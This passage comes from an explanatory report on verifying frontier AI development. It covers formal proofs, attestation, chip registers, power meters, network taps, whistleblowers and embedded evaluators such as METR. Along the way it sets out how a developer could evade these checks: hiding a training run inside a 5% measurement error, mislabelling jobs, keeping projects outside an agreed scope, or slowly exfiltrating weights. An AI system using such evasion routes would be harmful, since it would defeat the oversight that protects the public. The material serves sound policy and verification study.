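Remote attestation identifies a program, but somebody still has to work out what it does. Testing covers only the inputs that testers try, while a machine-checked proof can show that a program has a property for every input the proof covers.

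Such proofs have historically taken years of expert work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reports that Claude wrote proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. In May, Apple published a guide to formally verifying its own cryptography library. If proofs keep getting easier to produce, a regulator could reasonably require them for the most important parts of an attested service.

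The regulator would have to check what each proof covers. One of Anthropic's proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That is useful, but a loader could meet the same standard and still accept the wrong weights. Fenwick would need a separate proof that its loader rejects every file whose hash isn't on the list.

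CORDE uses a more limited automatic check for code that could leak users' data without logging it. The check took less than eight minutes for 184 lines of the agent's code and the library functions they call. It didn't examine the program that runs the model, which the researchers trusted to keep data inside the protected area.

A proof usually concerns source code, while attestation measures the compiled program that the machine runs. Fenwick should therefore make its software reproducible, so that anyone who compiles the published source gets exactly the same file. An inspector could then confirm that the program in the attestation report was compiled from the source code that the proof covers.

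## How inspectors, sensors and insiders could find undeclared activity

Fenwick AI, the fictional company with the signed log, could prove which software its attested servers run and still train a second model in a building it has never disclosed. Neither a risk label nor a signed log would reveal that model, because both cover only what a developer declares. Customers can refuse a model that has no record, but Fenwick may keep this one for its own staff.

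To find it, somebody would have to notice the chips, the electricity or the people involved.

### The case for starting with people and power meters

A developer can easily leave a training run out of a log, but the run still takes thousands of chips. The chips need power, cooling and a building, and somebody has to install them and replace the ones that break. Supporters of inspection can therefore argue that it is much harder to hide this physical evidence than to omit a log entry.

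They can also argue that a dishonest developer will cheat wherever the checks are weakest. If signed records make it risky to lie about declared work, the developer can stop declaring some of it, so better cryptography may only shift the cheating to undeclared work.

Inspectors may also notice things that no form covers. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably but hadn't yet doubled the pace. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had access to the private version of the report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in the private version was a speedup of just below two times, and Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. The public wording wasn't false, and a signature on that report would have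 verified, but only someone who had read both versions could tell how close the estimate was to a doubling.

This is a good argument for inspecting as well as logging. Inspectors still need logs to compare with their readings, because a power meter shows that a data centre was busy but not what it was doing.

### Declared and undeclared work

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND and four colleagues divide the problem into four checks:

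1. The developer did the declared work as it described.
2. The declared work follows the rules.
3. Known data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. Nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large collection of chips scattered over many sites.

Proofs of training and attested servers help with the first two checks. The last two concern undeclared activity. A developer has to evade only one of the four, so if an inspector has a 90% chance of catching a violation under each of the first three but only a 10% chance of finding a hidden data centre, a rational developer that wants to cheat will build one.

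Baker and colleagues limit their methods to work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. Looking for anything smaller would intrude on universities, small companies and eventually people's home computers. It would also require more precise measurements than anyone can make from outside a chip.

Inspectors could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as nuclear inspectors can. This would extend the default rule of positive attestation from single models to whole data centres, because a site without an acceptable account would count against its owner.

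### Six layers of checking

The framework has six layers, three technical and three that rely on people. Each could in principle cover all four checks by itself.

| Layer | What it could reveal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | A signed record of what each chip ran | The chip's owner may break the protection |
| Network taps | Traffic between chips that doesn't fit the declared work | Both sides have to trust the tap |
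| Power meters and other sensors | More activity than the declared work needs | Inspectors can't yet interpret the readings precisely |
| Whistleblower programmes | Anything an employee knows about | The people who know may be few and loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Accounts that don't agree | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Secret sites and plans | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

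Baker and colleagues judge that the layers involving people could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. Whistleblower programmes are the most ready, though nobody knows how well they would work. It will probably remain possible to evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

Chips offer the most detailed evidence because they can record their own code and data directly, but manufacturers often can't fix hardware flaws in chips they have already sold. Intel counted 55 flaws found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for protected computing. Replacing 4 million NVIDIA H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

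Separate devices avoid some of this expense because technicians can attach them to existing machines. A network tap copies a random sample of the data that passes between servers, and software looks for traffic that the declared work doesn't explain. But someone could also use a tap to spy on the developer or sabotage its work. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on one simple, open design, scan the devices and dismantle a random sample.

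They propose dividing control of the computers that analyse the evidence in a similar way. The inspectors would supply and guard the machines, while the developer would guard the room around them, block radio signals and search people on their way out. The inspectors could then trust the result, and the developer could be fairly confident that its weights stayed in the room.

Using several layers helps if they fail independently. Three layers that each have a 50% chance of exposing a secret run would together have an 87.5% chance. In practice, one mistake, such as overlooking a building, could defeat several layers, because neither taps nor power meters would be installed there.

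#### How many people know

The chance that somebody talks depends heavily on how many people are in on the secret. Suppose each of them has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. If 200 people know, the chance of at least one report is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

If only 20 people know, it falls to 18%. Both figures may be too high, because a developer can choose its most loyal employees for a secret project and a government can threaten their families.

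AI may make whistleblowing a weaker way to find undeclared activity. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that AI systems have begun to automate more of the work of building their successors. If AI agents do the programming and run the experiments, a secret project needs fewer people, so fewer could report it. Whistleblower programmes may be ready sooner than network taps, but they may become less useful around the time the taps improve.

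#### Looking for hidden chips

To find hidden data centres, inspectors could follow chips from the factory until somebody destroys them. Random checks would make this affordable. Suppose a register lists a million chips and a company has secretly moved 3,200 of them. If inspectors pick 1,000 entries at random and ask to see each chip, their chance of finding at least one missing is

1 − 0.9968¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96

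Some honest owners will have lost or scrapped a chip without updating the register, so one missing chip would justify questions but not a penalty. The check can't find chips that never entered the register, including those a factory made secretly or sold before the register began. Inspectors would need satellite images and intelligence to help find those.

### Counting a data centre's work

For a known data centre, inspectors can compare the work its chips could have done with the work its owner declared. Suppose Fenwick has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they achieve 40% of that speed. Over 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, they perform

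10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵

operations, about enough to reach the European Union's threshold for "systemic risk". If the inspector's estimate could be wrong by 5%, Fenwick could hide about 5 × 10²³ operations a month. It would need 19 months to hide a run of 10²⁵.

A bigger company can hide much more inside the same percentage.

| Chips | Operations in 30 days | Hidden by a 5% error | Time needed to hide 10²⁵ operations |
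|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²³ | 19 months |
| 50,000 | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 4 months |
| 200,000 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 1 month |

Much of the uncertainty comes from the 40% figure for how fast the jobs ran. If Fenwick reports that its jobs ran at 38% of full speed when they ran at 40%, a twentieth of its work goes unreported. If it reports 30%, a quarter does. The inspector therefore needs an independent estimate of how fast each declared job should run, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem. They would look for jobs that seem unnecessarily slow, chips that draw more power than the declared work requires, and patterns of power use that don't match that work.

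Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies account for their computing in chip-hours instead of operations. A company would log every job with its owner, the type of chip, the time and the data or model involved. It would publish a summary, perhaps every two weeks, showing how many chip-hours went to serving customers, making AI more capable and other research, and how many were idle. An outside auditor would check the summary, and the company would describe perhaps 30 projects chosen at random from those it had classed as not improving its AI.

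They acknowledge that this basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, since companies would be under great pressure to cheat. A company could rent chips elsewhere or mislabel work that makes its models more capable. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6%, which is precise enough for their main purpose of verifying a slowdown. In their illustrations, the share of chip-hours spent on more capable AI drops from 66% without a slowdown to 20% with one, a change an auditor could hardly miss. But a 6% error is too large to rule out a single secret run at a company with 200,000 chips.

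Machines reported as idle also need checking. In one example, 7% of computing power is idle. If a company with 200,000 chips secretly trained on the 14,000 it had reported as idle, it could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations in a month. A power meter should be good at detecting this, because a busy chip uses much more electricity than an idle one.

### Showing that a run didn't happen

A developer can use the same account to support a negative claim. Suppose Fenwick wants to show that it carried out no undeclared training run of 10²⁵ operations last year. Its 10,000 chips were available for 87.6 million chip-hours. Signed receipts from the chips cover 95% of those hours, which leaves 4.38 million chip-hours to explain.

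The inspector should assume that a secret job would have run efficiently, say at 60% of full speed. Each chip-hour has 3,600 seconds, so the unexplained time could have held at most

4.38 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 6 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴

operations. This is just under 10²⁵, so Fenwick's claim holds. With receipts for only 90% of the time, the figure would be 1.9 × 10²⁵ and the claim would fail, even if Fenwick had done nothing wrong.

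Fenwick doesn't have to reveal what its declared jobs were for, only how much chip time each one used. But it could record a secret training run as a month of customer requests, so the inspector would need to repeat a random sample of the declared jobs to check that the receipts are accurate. A run can also continue from one year into the next, so inspectors have to add up the unexplained chip time over the years. If 5% is unexplained in each of two years, the total leaves room for 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations.

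The whole calculation depends on a complete list of chips. Receipts from 10,000 machines can't show what an eleventh thousand did.

### When capable models need fewer chips

Kaplan says that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took no more than 10²⁶ operations, which makes them a difficult test for this approach. If training ran for 90 days at 40% of full speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 32,000 of the chips in the example. A run of 10²⁵ would need about 3,200, close to the smallest project that Baker's methods aim to detect. Efficiency gains make a model of a given ability easier to hide because training it takes fewer chips.

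backslashN started a forum discussion about the statement, and the replies turned to Plan A, a proposal for a verified slowdown agreed between the United States and China. Plan A would make new training methods public, on the assumption that inspectors could watch every cluster large enough to use them. One commenter thought secret projects would now be easier than the plan assumed, so a pause couldn't last as long. Another, Vladimir Nesov, was less worried because the most dangerous abilities may still need larger runs. He guessed matching Claude Fable 5.0 would take about 10²⁶ operations even with the newest methods.

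Both could be right, because inspectors may be able to find this year's most powerful secret project but not an equally powerful one a few years later. Baker and colleagues accept that nobody can indefinitely prevent a given level of AI ability from spreading. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced work and give others time to prepare defences.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a training compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone could miss capable models, and that relying on it had left an incident involving Hugging Face outside regulation, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵, although it expects this to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. The lower threshold would bring more models under the rules, but inspectors would also have to detect hidden clusters a tenth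 of the size.

The episode also shows how poorly outsiders can estimate training compute from public information. Nesov had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ operations for several Claude Opus models and now thinks some of them used less than 10²⁶. If he is right now, his earlier guess was more than three times too high for those models, a much larger error than a 5% dispute over power readings. Evaluators with access to the training records could check Kaplan's figure directly, without Anthropic having to publish them.

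Kaplan also discusses limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Loss could be a better guide to ability than the number of operations. But inspectors can only measure the loss of a model they know exists, so these limits can't replace the search for hidden chips.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The most developed form of inspection today relies on people. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) says they have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, but that Anthropic can require them to redact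 some sensitive findings.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic would rather let outsiders see the evidence and publish their conclusions. It is working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

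OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. An agreed scope seriously limits the search for undeclared activity, because a developer could try to keep a secret project outside it.

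#### What METR could and couldn't publish

METR's assessment of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic gives some idea of how useful such access is. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR saw internal training measurements and test scores for unreleased models, and talked to researchers. Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, though Anthropic could decline individual requests and METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times.

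METR also learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees, the kind of fact that public records leave out. A company may use a model internally for months, and even use it to help build the next one, while outsiders know only about the previous release.

But readers can't check much of the reasoning. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions freely and tell readers where redactions mattered. By contrast, the report on its earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), lists no redacted information that was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

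Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can judge both the companies and the evaluators. Cotra, who worked on a METR investigation, also thinks that most companies' safety claims are too vague to verify, and that outsiders should concentrate on producing new evidence. This is convincing for a claim such as "our model won't resist human control", but it applies less to the number of chips a company ran last month, a definite quantity that an auditor could check even if the total stayed confidential.

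#### Whether METR is independent enough

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors inside some banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* A bank can't dismiss its regulator, but Gyges argues that Anthropic could withdraw METR's authority at any time. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and too close to the people it inspects. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them.

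The hardest objection to answer is that the evaluator has little authority. If it found signs of a secret run, it could publish a warning, but it couldn't demand the electricity records of a building that Anthropic hadn't shown it. Social ties matter less if the evaluator publishes enough evidence for critics to check, so heavy redactions do more damage. DigiNotar's auditors were formally independent and still missed the company's weaknesses, so independence alone isn't enough.

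Evaluators also become targets. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes it an attractive target for anyone who wants either company's secrets. In March 2026 attackers stole a METR access key for publicly available models and ran up large charges. In May attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either case, but it counts both as near misses.

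### How far inspection should go

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei set out a possible law that would require the leading developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and have evaluators on their premises. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would answer part of Gyges's criticism, because a company could no longer dismiss its inspectors at will. The waiting period would be hard to enforce without inspectors, since nobody outside a company can see when it starts using a model internally.

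Plan A, from the AI 2040 scenario, would let the public see nearly all advanced AI research, including code, experiments and training runs. Model weights and some data would stay secret. Companies would keep their data centres, but American and Chinese auditors would make sure the machines logged their activity. Anyone could examine the logs, so a cheat couldn't predict which analyses people would try. AI would then have something closer to the many independent monitors who read web certificate logs.

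The main objection to Plan A is that it would leak training methods. Its supporters estimate, very roughly, that 67% of new methods would leak, compared with 14% under the strictest alternative they considered. They accept this because they fear badly informed regulation more than secret projects. That choice is riskier after Kaplan's statement, because a leaked method is more useful to a secret project that needs fewer chips.

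The plan would protect model weights partly by limiting the data that leaves a research site to about a megabyte per second. At that rate, the largest model that Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed, at 2,276 gigabytes, would take 26 days to leave. Throughout that time, a thief would have to disguise the stolen data as ordinary research output in a searchable public record. This would make theft harder, though someone might manage it with a smaller model.

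Amodei's version would protect companies' methods much better but would leave the public relying on a few evaluators and officials. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Anthropic already has evaluators and experience with risk reports, so it could follow such a law more easily than a new competitor could. Limiting the duties to developers with thousands of chips would spare most small companies, but not a new company trying to catch up with Anthropic.

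Inspection can also concentrate power in the inspectors. An inspector who knows where every large cluster is and what it is working on could use that information for espionage or to favour one company over another. The danger is greatest with chips that refuse to run unapproved work, because whoever approves the work could shut down a rival or a foreign country's hospitals by withholding approval. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. A milder design would let owners approve their own work but let inspectors see each approval. That design could not stop a dangerous run automatically, so a government that found one would have to act quickly by ordinary means.
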